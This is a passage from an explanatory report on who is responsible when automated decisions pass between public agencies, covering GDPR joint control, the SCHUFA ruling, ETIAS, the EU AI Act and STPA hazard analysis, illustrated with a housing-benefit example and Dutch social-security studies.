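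*Accountability* is a narrower term, which Bovens defines in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A monthly report that nobody can question isn't accountability in this sense. Bovens adds that public bodies face a "problem of many eyes" because they answer to several forums. The municipality answers to its elected council about money and to the tribunal about single cases, while the data service answers to the ministry. Even a strict forum may ask only about its own part.

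*Legal liability* means that a court can order a body to pay or impose another sanction. A body can be liable without being at fault. The tribunal may annul a suspension that rests entirely on an employer's mistake, and the municipality may owe the tenant money even though its officers were careful. Nissenbaum wants to keep liability separate from accountability, because once somebody has compensated the victim, everyone else tends to stop asking who did what.

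Tenants care most about the *duty to repair*. Somebody has to restore the payment, cancel the debt, correct the wage record and look for other tenants with the same problem. None of this has to wait until the agencies agree on who is to blame. It makes sense to assign each repair to the agency that can carry it out, so the municipality would restore the payment and the tax agency would correct the record. The search for other tenants is harder to assign because it requires combining the data service's list of flags with the municipality's list of suspensions.

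### Joint controllers

The law has to assign responsibility even where philosophers disagree. In Europe, the GDPR assigns much of it, and gives most duties to the *data controller*, the body that decides why and how personal data is processed.

Under Article 26, two or more bodies that together determine the purposes and means of processing personal data are *joint controllers*. They must agree openly who does what, in particular who informs people and who answers their requests, unless a statute has already divided the duties. They must also make the essence of the arrangement available to the people concerned. Whatever they agree, a person may exercise data protection rights against any of them. If several controllers are responsible for damage from the same processing, another article makes each liable for all of it and lets the one that pays recover the others' shares.

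Joint control is valuable to a tenant because she can complain without first working out which agency made the mistake. But it covers only part of the chain. In the 2019 *Fashion ID* case, about a shop's website with an embedded Facebook button, the EU's Court of Justice held the shop jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and passing them on, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By analogy, the data service and the municipality may be joint controllers for the match, while the municipality alone is responsible for imposing the suspension and the debt.

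Case C-231/22, decided in January 2024, involved something closer to a chain of public bodies. A Belgian notary had included personal details, among them bank account numbers, in a company notice that did not need them. The notary sent the notice to a court registry, which passed it on to the official journal, and the journal printed it as received. The Court held that the body running the journal could be a data controller even though national law required it to publish the notice and gave it no power to edit. That body was also solely responsible for its own step, unless national law made the responsibility joint. A public body therefore cannot avoid responsibility for its own step just because it passed on what it had received.

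The GDPR also governs only the handling of personal data, so it gives a tenant little help if every record is correct but the ministry's rule is cruel.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dividing the work between agencies makes this easy to get around, because the supplier can say that it only calculates a score and the recipient can say that a human makes the decision.

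The Court of Justice closed part of that gap on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman's ability to repay, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and described in general terms how it worked, but kept the weights secret. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were concerned that otherwise neither company would be answerable to the person scored, since the lender usually cannot explain a score it did not make.

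How far this applies between public agencies is less certain. The ruling refers to contracts, and a municipality that suspends rent benefit isn't ending one. But the ruling's reasoning doesn't depend on there being a contract, and Article 22 also binds public bodies. A plain data match doesn't produce a probability, but Article 22 covers automated processing in general.

The bigger obstacle is the test of whether the recipient draws strongly on what the supplier sends. With the payslip check in place, the municipality suspends 3,180 of the 6,700 tenants the data service flags, or 47%. An officer has looked at evidence, and the flag only started the inquiry. Without the check, the municipality would suspend every flagged tenant, and the flag would look very much like a decision. Dropping the check would therefore change the data service's legal position without its knowledge. A supplier that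 wants to comply with the ruling has the same duty to find out how recipients use what it sends, but now a court can enforce it.

A score that only sets the order of work, like DWP's for housing-benefit reviews, probably falls outside the ruling. Being chosen for a review is a nuisance, though it would take some argument to call it a legal or similarly significant effect. (The ruling doesn't bind British courts in any case, because it came after Britain had left the EU.)

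Governments also have an exception that SCHUFA lacked, because Article 22 allows automated decisions authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards. Between public agencies, the ruling will therefore often shift the dispute to whether the statute behind the match meets these conditions. French administrative law avoids the threshold in another way. *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025) describes a duty to tell people how much an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it processed, where the data came from, and what parameters it used. The duty applies even if the algorithm only contributed to an official's decision.

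### Chain decisions

In a *chain decision*, an agency automatically relies on an earlier decision or record made by another agency. In the doctoral thesis *Geautomatiseerde ketenbesluiten & rechtsbescherming* ("Automated chain decisions and legal protection", 2018), the Dutch legal scholar Marlies van Eck found that a person must often contest the early record before its later effects appear.

Suppose that in June the tax agency sends a tenant a notice that overstates her income for last year by 3,000. A tax credit absorbs the difference, so she owes nothing extra and sees no reason to object within the six weeks allowed by general Dutch administrative law. In October the municipality's software uses the same figure to cut her housing benefit by 60 a month. She objects at once. The municipality correctly replies that it has to use the registered income, which the tax agency determines. The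 tax agency replies, also correctly, that the six weeks ended in the summer.

Neither agency has broken a rule, and each has a procedure for complaints. The tenant's mistake was not foreseeing in June how a different agency would use the figure. She would have needed a map of the government's data exchanges, which the government may not have.

There are decent reasons for letting decisions become final. An agency can't plan if any old record can be reopened at any time, and two agencies that each work out the same person's income will sometimes reach different answers. Dutch law also generally requires agencies that use the national registers to report entries they doubt, but this doesn't help when no officer looks at the entry. An obvious fix would be to restart the six-week objection period when a record first causes a new kind of loss. The tax agency would then face late objections, but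 mostly to figures that had led to such a loss.

Van Eck's finding also shows a limit of the SCHUFA ruling. The ruling lets people challenge the supplier directly, earlier in the chain, but an early challenge helps only those who know what later decisions to expect.

### Roles divided by statute

Legislators can try to settle all this in advance. The EU did so for ETIAS, its planned travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need a visa, such as British and American tourists. Travellers to 30 European countries will fill in an online form and pay €20, and software will screen them before they leave home. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) divides the work like this:

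| Task | Body |
|---|---|
| Specify the risks to screen for | European Commission |
| Turn the risks into screening rules | ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, after consulting a Screening Board |
| Advise on fundamental rights | Fundamental Rights Guidance Board |
| Run the software | eu-LISA, the EU's agency for large IT systems |
| Check that a hit really concerns the applicant | ETIAS Central Unit |
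| Decide the application after a confirmed or doubtful hit | ETIAS National Unit of the responsible country |
| Hear appeals | The country that took the decision, under its own law |

The software compares each application with other records. For example, it checks whether the applicant is subject to an arrest alert or entry ban, and whether they answered yes to any background question. The *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026) lists the EU's databases on visas, border crossings, alerts and foreign nationals' criminal records among the sources. The software also applies the screening rules, which combine traits such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation. If there is no hit, the applicant gets an authorisation automatically. If there is a hit, staff at the Central Unit check whether the record belongs to the applicant. If it does, or if they are unsure, the case goes to a National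 Unit.

Two of the rules address problems from the housing case. If one country's record caused the hit, that country normally has to decide the application, so the agency that supplied the data also makes the decision and has to defend its own record. A National Unit may never refuse someone automatically because a screening rule produced a hit, and must assess the person individually. The regulation also makes Frontex the data controller for the central system, each National Unit the data controller for its own country's processing, and eu-LISA responsible for information security.

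Even so, dividing the work leaves gaps in responsibility. A traveller who appeals in Lisbon can dispute the refusal, but the rule that flagged her came from an EU agency in Warsaw. A Portuguese judge sees one case at a time and can't declare an EU act invalid without referring the question to the Court of Justice. The Fundamental Rights Guidance Board can look at the rules as a whole, but it only gives advice. Individual assessment may also become a formality, as the payslip check did, if a National Unit has too many hits and too few people.

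Nobody can yet tell how well the division works, because ETIAS has not started. The Commission had planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026, but in July it told the consumer organisation Which? that it would set a date once all conditions were in place (Which?, *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*). ETIAS depends on the EU's new biometric border checks being fully operational, and those have caused long queues at some airports. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) described the August postponement as indefinite. In mid-October there was still no date, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, thought a launch in 2026 unlikely.

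### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns responsibility according to a body's role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. Public bodies can be either. The Act imposes the heaviest duties for high-risk systems, which include those that authorities use to judge people's eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits.

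Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation, and design the system to record events and allow human oversight. They must also give deployers usable instructions and show that the system conforms to the rules before anyone uses it. Deployers, as Kastanas and Pavlidis summarise, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, ensure that the input data are relevant and representative, monitor its performance, report serious incidents, and stop using the system if necessary. Before using the system, public deployers must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. Anyone significantly harmed by a decision based on such a system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it.

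None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Systems on the list of sensitive uses, which includes benefits, have until 2 December 2027, and AI inside regulated products such as machinery has until 2 August 2028. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave ETIAS and several other EU databases until the end of 2030, if they were in service before August 2027.

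When the Act's duties take effect, they will cover only parts of the housing-benefit chain. The match compares two figures and applies a threshold that officials chose. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so the match could suspend benefits for all 4,900 tenants without the Act applying. Kastanas and Pavlidis see a related gap in the Act, which exempts some listed systems from the high-risk class if their actual use is harmless but doesn't add unlisted systems whose actual use is harmful.

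If the data service trained the risk score on past cases, the score probably counts as an AI system, and the data service would be its provider. It is less clear whether the municipality is a deployer, because it never touches the model and only receives a file of scores. If receiving the file counts as using the system, the municipality has to oversee and explain a system it cannot inspect, relying only on the provider's instructions. Otherwise, the data service is both provider and deployer, and the duty of human oversight falls on an agency that never meets a tenant. The tax agency is neither provider nor deployer, although the error may have begun in its wage records.

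## How does a control-structure analysis find hazards between agencies?

The GDPR and the AI Act mostly give each body its own duties, whereas safety engineers have a method that starts from the connections between bodies. The method rests on a theory of why accidents happen, which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calls *STAMP* (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its central claim is that a system can be unsafe even when every part works as specified. On this view, accidents come from inadequate control over how the parts behave together, and a broken part is only one way to lose that control.

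The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and Thomas (2018), gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A local car-hire firm had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the hire cars were disabled during the crossing and could not drive ashore. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device had worked as the firm intended, and the ferries had sailed as usual.

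An older method, *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), starts from the ways individual parts can fail. As Harrington (2025) describes it in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, analysts list the components, work out how each could fail and how that would affect the system, note the existing safeguards, and estimate how likely and severe each failure is. For the imaginary housing-benefit match, they might list a payroll report that never arrives, a corrupted file of flags, and a letter sent to an old address.

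Those risks are real, and Harrington rates FMEA as excellent at finding single failures that can bring down a whole system. Some versions also cover human error, so a careful analyst might well list "officer skips the payslip check". But FMEA struggles to identify harm that results from several failures together or occurs when nothing has failed.

Leveson and Thomas trace this weakness to the assumption that a system's parts behave the same way alone as together. This holds for weight, so an engineer can weigh the pieces of a complicated object separately and add up the results. Safety can't be added up this way if the parts behave differently together, as the data service's flags do. A flag leads to a request for payslips while the municipality checks its cases, but the same flag stops a tenant's rent money once the checks end.

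### One control loop

STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. In the housing case, the municipality's benefit officer is a *controller*, someone who directs a process, in this case the payment of a tenant's benefit. The officer can take *control actions*, such as suspending the payment. The officer learns what state the process is in from *feedback*, such as a payslip or an angry phone call, and uses it to form a *process model*, a set of beliefs about the process (for example, that this tenant has a second job). The officer then decides what to do next.

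A controller with a wrong process model can do damage even when it follows every instruction. Leveson and Thomas explain the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, this way. Sensors in the landing legs signalled touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. The software's requirements did not mention these signals, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running yet, but the programmers had it start early to even out the load on the processor. The software took the false signals for a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

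### Losses and hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards before they do harm. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and work out the loss scenarios.

A *loss* is any outcome that the people concerned regard as unacceptable. The housing case has at least three:

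- **L-1:** A tenant falls into debt or loses her home.
- **L-2:** Public money goes to people who are not entitled to it.
- **L-3:** Eligible tenants stop claiming because they distrust the system.

The list depends on whom the analysts ask. A ministry that drew it up alone might stop at L-2.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under bad enough conditions. Two will do here, each linked to its losses:

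- **H-1:** The system withholds benefit from an eligible tenant (L-1, L-3).
- **H-2:** The system pays benefit to an ineligible tenant (L-1, L-2).

H-2 can lead to L-1 because the tenant may have to pay the money back. H-1 doesn't always make a tenant lose her home, since she may have savings or a patient landlord. STPA assumes she has neither, because the agencies control the payment but not landlords. "The officer skips the payslip check" is a possible cause of H-1, not a hazard in this sense. Analysts who start with causes tend to overlook the less obvious ones.

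Reversing each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. The system must keep paying eligible tenants and must not pay ineligible ones. A further constraint is that if the system stops an eligible tenant's payment, it must detect the mistake and restore the money before the next rent is due.

The first two constraints conflict. The payslip check, for example, protects eligible tenants but leaves a few more ineligible ones on benefit. STPA reveals this conflict, and analysts can rank the losses, but the ranking is a political choice that someone has to defend.

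### The control structure

The second step is a map of who directs whom and what information comes back. In words, the housing map looks like this:

| Body | What it directs | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Rules and money for the benefit | Number of suspensions, estimated overpayments | How many suspended tenants were eligible |
| Tribunal | Restoring payments in the cases it hears | What appellants and the municipality tell it | What happened to tenants who never appealed |
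| Municipality | Suspending and restoring payments | Flags, complaints, and payslips if it asks for them | How often the flags are wrong |
| Data service | The matching software | Wage records, declared earnings, the result of an old trial | What the municipality does with a flag |
| Tax agency | Employers' wage reports | What employers file each month | Who relied on a figure that was later corrected |

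On the map, a body with authority appears above those it directs. Arrows for control actions point down, arrows for feedback point up, and arrows for other information can point sideways. The data service's flags to the municipality go sideways because the service cannot order the municipality to suspend anyone. An arrow shows only that a channel exists, so a controller may still ignore an instruction, and a report may never arrive.

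Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing the map can expose flaws, such as a controller without the feedback it needs, or feedback that goes to someone who cannot act on it. The housing map has both flaws. The municipality never sees the trial result, and the data service has the result but can't lift a suspension.

Analysts may disagree about whether a flag is a command or information. Once the municipality suspends every flagged tenant, a flag works much like a command, and analysts could draw it as a control action. Leveson and Thomas say that such choices rarely affect the results much. Analysts would find a missing flag in the third step if they treat flags as commands, and in the fourth if they treat them as information.

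### Suspending a payment in four unsafe ways

Whether a control action is safe usually depends on the context. Suspending a payment can ruin one tenant even if it is the right decision for another, so the third step is to find the contexts in which each action creates a hazard. The *Handbook* gives four types of *unsafe control action*. Some papers list more, but Leveson and Thomas treat finer distinctions as subcategories of these four.

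| Type | "Suspend payment" in the housing case | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The municipality does not suspend the payment when the tenant's earnings make her ineligible | H-2 |
| Given | The municipality suspends the payment when the tenant is eligible | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The municipality suspends an eligible tenant's payment before her deadline for sending payslips has passed | H-1 |
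| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The municipality keeps the suspension in place after payslips have shown that the tenant is eligible | H-1 |

The wording has five parts: a controller, a type, an action, a context and a link to a hazard. The context has to describe the tenant's real situation. Writing "when the officer wrongly thinks the tenant is ineligible" would be a mistake at this stage, because it assumes one explanation and leaves out others. An officer might also suspend an eligible tenant because a manager told him to, or because he clicked on the wrong name.

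The same exercise applies to every other action on the map, including those of the ministry and the tribunal. For instance, the tribunal's order for the municipality to restore a payment can come too late, after the landlord has gone to court.

### A loss scenario across three bodies

The last step is to work out why an unsafe control action would happen. In the second row of the table, for example, the municipality suspends an eligible tenant.

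The tax agency decides to let small employers file their payroll reports two weeks late. A café worker earns 1,200 a month and has declared it correctly. Her employer reports her April wages in the middle of May and her May wages at the end of May. The data service's software assigns wages to the month in which the report arrives, so it records nothing for April and 2,400 for May and flags her. The municipality, which no longer asks for payslips, suspends her benefit.

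Each body acted on a belief that had once served it well:

- The tax agency believed that a two-week delay would make no difference, which is true for collecting tax.
- The data service believed that reports arriving in May covered wages for May, and that the municipality checked every flag.
- The municipality believed that a flag meant undeclared earnings.

A complete scenario also explains why nobody corrected these beliefs. Here, the data-sharing agreement lists the fields in each wage record but doesn't require the tax agency to announce a change in filing dates or provide for the municipality to send back results. The software would not have flagged the café worker if filing had been prompt, and an officer would probably have cleared her after checking her payslips.

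This is why Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes one by one. "Late payroll report" and "no payslip check" would each look tolerable on a list, and the analysis would revert to a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

STPA also looks for scenarios in which a controller acts correctly but the action has no effect. For example, an officer might lift the café worker's suspension after the month's payment file has gone to the bank, so the worker still isn't paid that month.

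### The constraints that follow

The table and the scenario yield rules that each body can follow and an outsider can test:

1. The municipality must ask for payslips, and wait until the deadline, before it suspends a payment because of a flag.
2. It must suspend the payment promptly if the payslips show that the tenant is ineligible.
3. It must restore the payment within two working days of seeing payslips that prove the tenant eligible.
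4. It must tell the data service each month how many flags the payslips disproved, and warn it before changing the check.
5. The tax agency must warn the data service before it changes when employers report.
6. The data service must not flag a tenant for a month until the reports for that month are due.

The first three could come from a good internal audit of the municipality. The fourth and fifth concern messages that one body needs but another has no reason of its own to send. The sixth depends on the fifth, because the data service can't wait for a deadline it doesn't know about.

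A written constraint needs someone with the authority to enforce it. The housing ministry can instruct the municipality but not the tax agency, which answers to a different minister. The lowest official with power over both may be the prime minister, who is unlikely to deal with a detail like payroll dates. The analysis can identify this missing level of control, but the government has to create it.

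### What is different about several controllers

When a process has one controller, the analyst mainly checks whether that controller's beliefs about the process are correct, but when there are several, the analyst must also check their beliefs about each other. Leveson and Thomas warn that parallel controllers may make assumptions about one another's actions and let responsibility become diffuse. Leveson's work points to three kinds of problems.

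A *gap* occurs when each controller thinks another is in charge. In 1999 the United States lost a military communications satellite after a typing error in the rocket's flight data. Several groups had tested the guidance software, and each assumed that another was testing it with the real data. In the same way, the municipality and the data service can each assume that the other is dealing with the bad flags.

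An *overlap* exists where two controllers act on the same thing. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after an air traffic controller and the on-board warning system gave conflicting instructions. One crew followed the air traffic controller and the other followed the warning system. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source. Similarly, the tribunal and the municipality both control a tenant's payment. If the tribunal restores the payment and the municipality stops it again the next day because of a new flag from the same wage error, the tenant remains unpaid despite winning her appeal.

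Agencies' process models can also diverge over time. The data service was right to believe that the municipality checked payslips, but that belief became false when the municipality dropped the check. An agency's beliefs about another agency stay accurate only if someone keeps updating them.

An analyst can look for these problems one pair of bodies at a time. The five bodies in the table make ten pairs, and adding the data-sharing board makes fifteen. For each pair, the analyst can ask what each body assumes the other does, whether both can act on the same thing, and how either would learn that the other had changed. This is a useful start, but it would not find the café worker's case, which arose from interactions among three bodies. Leveson and Thomas list several assumptions that fail in complex systems, including the assumption that interactions can be examined in pairs.

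### The Veterans Affairs study

Full STPAs of public decision software are still uncommon. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, carried one out for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans. They studied software that alerts doctors and nurses to problems such as dangerous drug combinations. The software applies about 4,000 rules within Oracle's patient-record system, parts of which the VA shares with the Department of Defense.

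The team interviewed experts on the system, identified six losses and three hazards, drew the control structure, and built its main scenarios from 13 unsafe control actions. The results include all three kinds of problems between controllers.

Councils of clinicians requested the rules, and a health IT team judged whether they were feasible and wrote them. The biggest gap was that no one was responsible for checking afterwards whether a rule still matched medical guidelines or helped patients. Many groups assumed that the IT team did this. Only three or four people there managed all 4,000 rules, and they mostly learned that a rule was broken when a clinician chose to report it.

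One example of an overlap was a rule that copied a patient's latest recorded weight into the field that staff use to calculate doses. Staff on hospital wards valued the rule because doctors there often forgot to fill in the field. Cancer specialists needed the weight to stay fixed during a course of chemotherapy, but the rule could change it after a routine visit to another doctor. Staff then had to review the treatment plan by hand.

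Information about the rules had also become fragmented. About a third of the rules came from the vendor, which did not reliably announce new versions, so the VA was several versions behind on some of them. Staff carefully recorded the reasons for each rule when they approved it, but nothing linked those reasons to the live rule. Detailed logs were kept for only 30 days. Investigators of patient harm sent the IT team no structured feedback, even when a rule had caused the harm.

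The study also found that clinicians' apparent override rate for alerts, about 90%, was misleading because it included purely informational messages whose only button was "OK".

Thomas and colleagues recommend above all that the VA appoint a formal owner for the rules, with duties that survive reorganisations and staff turnover. This recommendation is specific enough to act on, but it is harder to tell how much STPA contributed to it. Interviewees consistently named the lack of ownership as a major problem, so an ordinary review that talked to the same people might have found it too. The team, which included the two people who wrote the *Handbook*, did not compare STPA with another method or measure whether the recommendations made patients safer.

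### Earlier work in the Netherlands

Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) had already applied Leveson's concepts to government in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, though without carrying out an STPA. They interviewed 12 Dutch professionals at ten public organisations, some of whom worked with machine-learned systems while others supervised their use, and sorted the answers by system-safety concepts.

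Several answers concerned the boundaries between organisations. In one case, a citizen kept receiving wrong decisions until everyone involved met and discovered that the receiving agency understood the data differently from the agency that had issued it. Another interviewee saw a danger in overlapping responsibilities, because people who know someone else is also responsible tend to assume things will be all right.

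Delfos and colleagues also looked for what the interviewees left out. Interviewees did not mention explicit safety constraints or the tendency of systems to become riskier over time, and they said little about control structures. These omissions are weaker evidence than the cases they did describe, because the interviewers asked broadly about risks and ways to reduce them, and an official may have a good map of responsibilities without mentioning it.

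Overseers' responsibilities can also have gaps and overlaps, and one of the study's observations illustrates this without depending on the interviews. The Dutch parliament made the national data protection authority the country's "algorithm watchdog" but did not extend its legal mandate, which still came from the GDPR. Several other auditors and supervisors had also published reports on government algorithms, and it was unclear how they divided the work.

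### Working backwards from an accident

Analysts use STPA to look for harm that has not happened yet, and its retrospective counterpart, *CAST* (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), to study an accident. In CAST, they draw the control structure as it was at the time, identify the constraints that the system violated, and ask why each controller's decisions seemed reasonable to the people who made them.

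The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen had earlier proposed the *AcciMap*, a diagram of the decisions, events and conditions that led to an accident. It arranges them by level, from government at the top to the physical scene at the bottom, with arrows from causes to effects. An AcciMap of the wrong suspensions might run from a budget cut in parliament, through a staff shortage and the end of the payslip check, to unpaid rent.

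In a CAST analysis of the same case, the analyst would focus on the control loops, examining what the data service believed about the check and why no channel existed to correct that belief. The AcciMap is easier to read and suits a story with a clear sequence. It can include a missing report if the analyst thinks of it, but CAST makes the analyst look for one by checking what feedback should come back for every control action.

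CAST also avoids assigning blame, because officials who fear punishment hide facts that investigators need. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the method call blame "the enemy of safety" and leave it to the courts. Delfos and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and accountability.

Thompson's criticism of inquiries that name no one also applies to CAST. A government that wants both to learn from a failure and to judge the officials involved probably needs two separate inquiries.

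### Is the analysis worth the trouble?

The analysis takes a lot of work. If each of the five bodies in the housing case has four control actions, and each action is checked against the four types of unsafe control action, the third step alone has 80 combinations to check before anyone writes a scenario. Thomas and colleagues had to limit the scope of their study to finish it within the contract period.

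Leveson and Thomas reply that STPA has turned out much cheaper than traditional methods, but they are describing a method they developed. Their account also rests largely on engineering projects, where one organisation can usually order everyone to take part. Their practical advice is more persuasive. They suggest starting with a coarse map, grouping similar controllers, and adding detail only where a hazard requires it. A first map of the housing case would take a few people from each agency perhaps a day or two.

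The results also depend on who does the analysis. Harrington argues that analysts without training in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment and procedures) may miss critical hazards, and offers prompts to help them. Researchers who tested STPA found that its reliability and validity were weak to moderate, although it identified more risks than the two other methods they tested.

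Pooling separate analyses may help. Dallat and Salmon's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* found that individuals using a related method performed poorly, but their combined analyses did significantly better. Experts also thought some of the apparent false alarms looked like credible risks. If the same holds for STPA, the housing agencies should each draw the map separately and then compare. Disagreements between the maps would be worth examining even if it doesn't, since they show where one agency is wrong about another.

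No one can prove that an analysis is complete. Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe control action are provably exhaustive, so every unsafe action fits one of them, but an analyst may still miss some of the contexts that make an action unsafe. An analyst who leaves a body off the map will also miss its actions. The housing table, for example, omits the municipality's debt team, which can keep recovering money after an officer has lifted the suspension. Thomas and colleagues say that their own list is not exhaustive. The risk of omissions is a reason to repeat the analysis when something changes, but not to prefer FMEA, an older method that can't guarantee completeness either.

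The most serious weakness of control-structure analysis is the lack of evidence about whether it reduces accidents. According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios that traditional methods found and many more. But finding more scenarios does not necessarily prevent more accidents, and a long list can make the important ones harder to notice. Independent researchers are also cautious about retrospective methods such as CAST and AcciMap. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues point to a lack of formal research on whether such methods are reliable and valid, and call for more before people use them with confidence. Their *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* found no meaningful overall difference between CAST, AcciMap and a third method in how consistently analysts repeated their own findings.

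Engineers lack this evidence for a fair reason: aircraft crash so rarely that it would take decades to show that one method of analysis prevents more crashes than another. Benefit agencies could gather evidence much sooner because they make thousands of similar decisions every month. A ministry could ask ten municipalities to adopt the six constraints this year and another ten to wait until next year. It could then check a random sample of tenants whose benefits were suspended in each group and compare how many had been eligible all along.

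## What did control-structure analyses find in Dutch social security?

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have applied STPA to Dutch social security in three studies. They mapped two national benefit agencies and the records around them, a tool that one municipality uses for welfare claims, and the fraud checks behind the childcare benefits scandal. Roel Dobbe worked on all three studies, so any findings they share are weaker evidence than if three separate teams had reached them.

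### Two agencies and a network

UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, pays unemployment, sickness and disability benefits. SVB, the Social Insurance Bank, pays state pensions and child benefit. Municipalities pay social assistance. All of them exchange records through SUWInet.

SVB designed its systems to decide most pension and child benefit claims automatically and refer difficult ones to officials. UWV uses *risk scans* to select people to investigate. The scan supplies 70% of an investigator's cases and the other 30% are chosen at random, but the investigator can't tell which are which. This discourages investigators from assuming guilt and lets UWV compare the scan with random selection. The British figures on housing benefit lack such a comparison.

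Segeren and colleagues wanted to know how such systems could harm people. They started with an *actor analysis*, a survey of who is involved in a problem, what each party wants and what power it has. They based it on published documents and interviews with eight experts from UWV, the interior ministry, the Court of Audit, the National Ombudsman, the human rights institute, the council that represents claimants, Amnesty International and a government IT advisory group.

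The team then carried out an STPA, drawing one control structure for UWV, one for SVB, and one for the ministries, supervisors and other bodies around them. An STPA usually covers only one or a few organisations, so the third structure was an addition to the method.

### Double binds

UWV and SVB need algorithms to pay benefits efficiently, but they must also govern those algorithms to prevent harm to people. Segeren and colleagues call this a "tragic double bind", borrowing the phrase from Kuziemski and Misuraca. For example, if SVB suspected a fault in its child benefit software, it could halt automatic decisions and make families wait, or continue and risk repeating the fault.

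The actor analysis found three more double binds. The agencies have to take care over each person but standardise their work to save money. They have to help claimants and investigate them for fraud. They should find a solution that fits the individual while treating everybody equally.

The balance between efficiency and care shifts with politics. Ministers and parliament pressed for efficiency and action against fraud in the early 2010s, and for more care after the childcare benefits scandal. Segeren and colleagues see the pressure for efficiency returning, this time because of AI and staff shortages.

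A rule that prevents one harm can make another more likely, as with the payslip check in the imaginary housing case. Such double binds help explain why an agency might leave a known hazard in place. But Segeren concedes in the 2024 thesis behind the study that the team did not explicitly use them in the STPA, so it missed a chance to mark these conflicts on its maps.

### Losses, hazards and scenarios

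The study lists six losses:

1. A person receives benefits without being entitled to them, through fraud or by accident.
2. A person does not use benefits they are entitled to.
3. An agency gets someone's entitlement or amount wrong.
4. An agency investigates or penalises someone unjustly or out of proportion.
5. A person does not get help efficiently.
6. A person cannot exercise their rights.

Segeren's thesis lists seven losses, because it counts fraud and accident separately. It deliberately leaves out the agencies' own losses, such as money and reputation.

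Three broad hazards can lead to these losses:

| Hazard | Losses |
|---|---|
| Software uses flawed logic | 3, 4, 5 |
| Software uses flawed information | 1, 3, 4 |
| A citizen misunderstands the part that algorithms play in the benefits system | 1, 2, 6 |

The team grouped unsafe control actions by where they happen. Some happen where officials or software deal with claimants, for instance when they calculate a benefit or open an investigation. Others happen elsewhere in the agency, such as when managers write instructions or developers update a model. The rest happen outside the agency, when parliament passes a law or another agency's records arrive automatically.

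Each hazard then became a loss scenario. In the scenario about flawed logic, developers build a mistaken idea of claimants' lives into the software because the agency consulted claimants too narrowly. Managers watch a fixed set of performance figures, which don't reveal the mistake. UWV may do better, since Segeren's interviewee there said the agency also tracks how many complaints follow from its risk scans.

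In the scenario about misunderstanding, a claimant receives a decision with little information about the software used to make it. She complains about the result without mentioning an algorithm. The supervisor doesn't look for one, so nobody learns whether other people have the same problem.

### Following a flawed record

The scenario about flawed information is the one that runs between agencies. It has five steps:

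1. An agency keeps a record for its own purposes. The record may be wrong or out of date, or it may use a term in a way that suits only that agency.
2. UWV or SVB receives the record through SUWInet, but may not see how the other agency defines it.
3. Software or an official uses the record to set or change a benefit. A change in the record can also set off an investigation.
4. The claimant gets too much or too little, or comes under suspicion.
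5. The claimant can't tell where the mistake came from, and the paying agency depends on the supplier to correct it.

SVB pays a lower pension to people who live with a partner. If a pensioner's partner moves out in March and the municipality doesn't register the move until May, SVB's software underpays the pensioner until then. The same delay hardly matters to the municipality if it only needs to know where to send polling cards.

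Segeren's remedy is for the agencies to agree on how they handle shared data. The thesis proposes four constraints:

- An agency that uses another agency's data must understand how the supplier collects, defines and stores them, and how good they are.
- Agencies that regularly share data must have common standards.
- They must map the connections between their systems, including the automatic effects of a change and the laws behind each link.
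- Anyone checking a decision based on shared data must be able to trace it back to those data.

These constraints are sensible, but an outsider would struggle to test most of them. It is unclear, for example, how well SVB has to understand a municipality's register. The two-day deadline for restoring payments in the housing case was much easier to check. The constraint on tracing could be made just as precise by requiring UWV and SVB to store, with every decision, the source and date of each record they used.

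### The problem of scope

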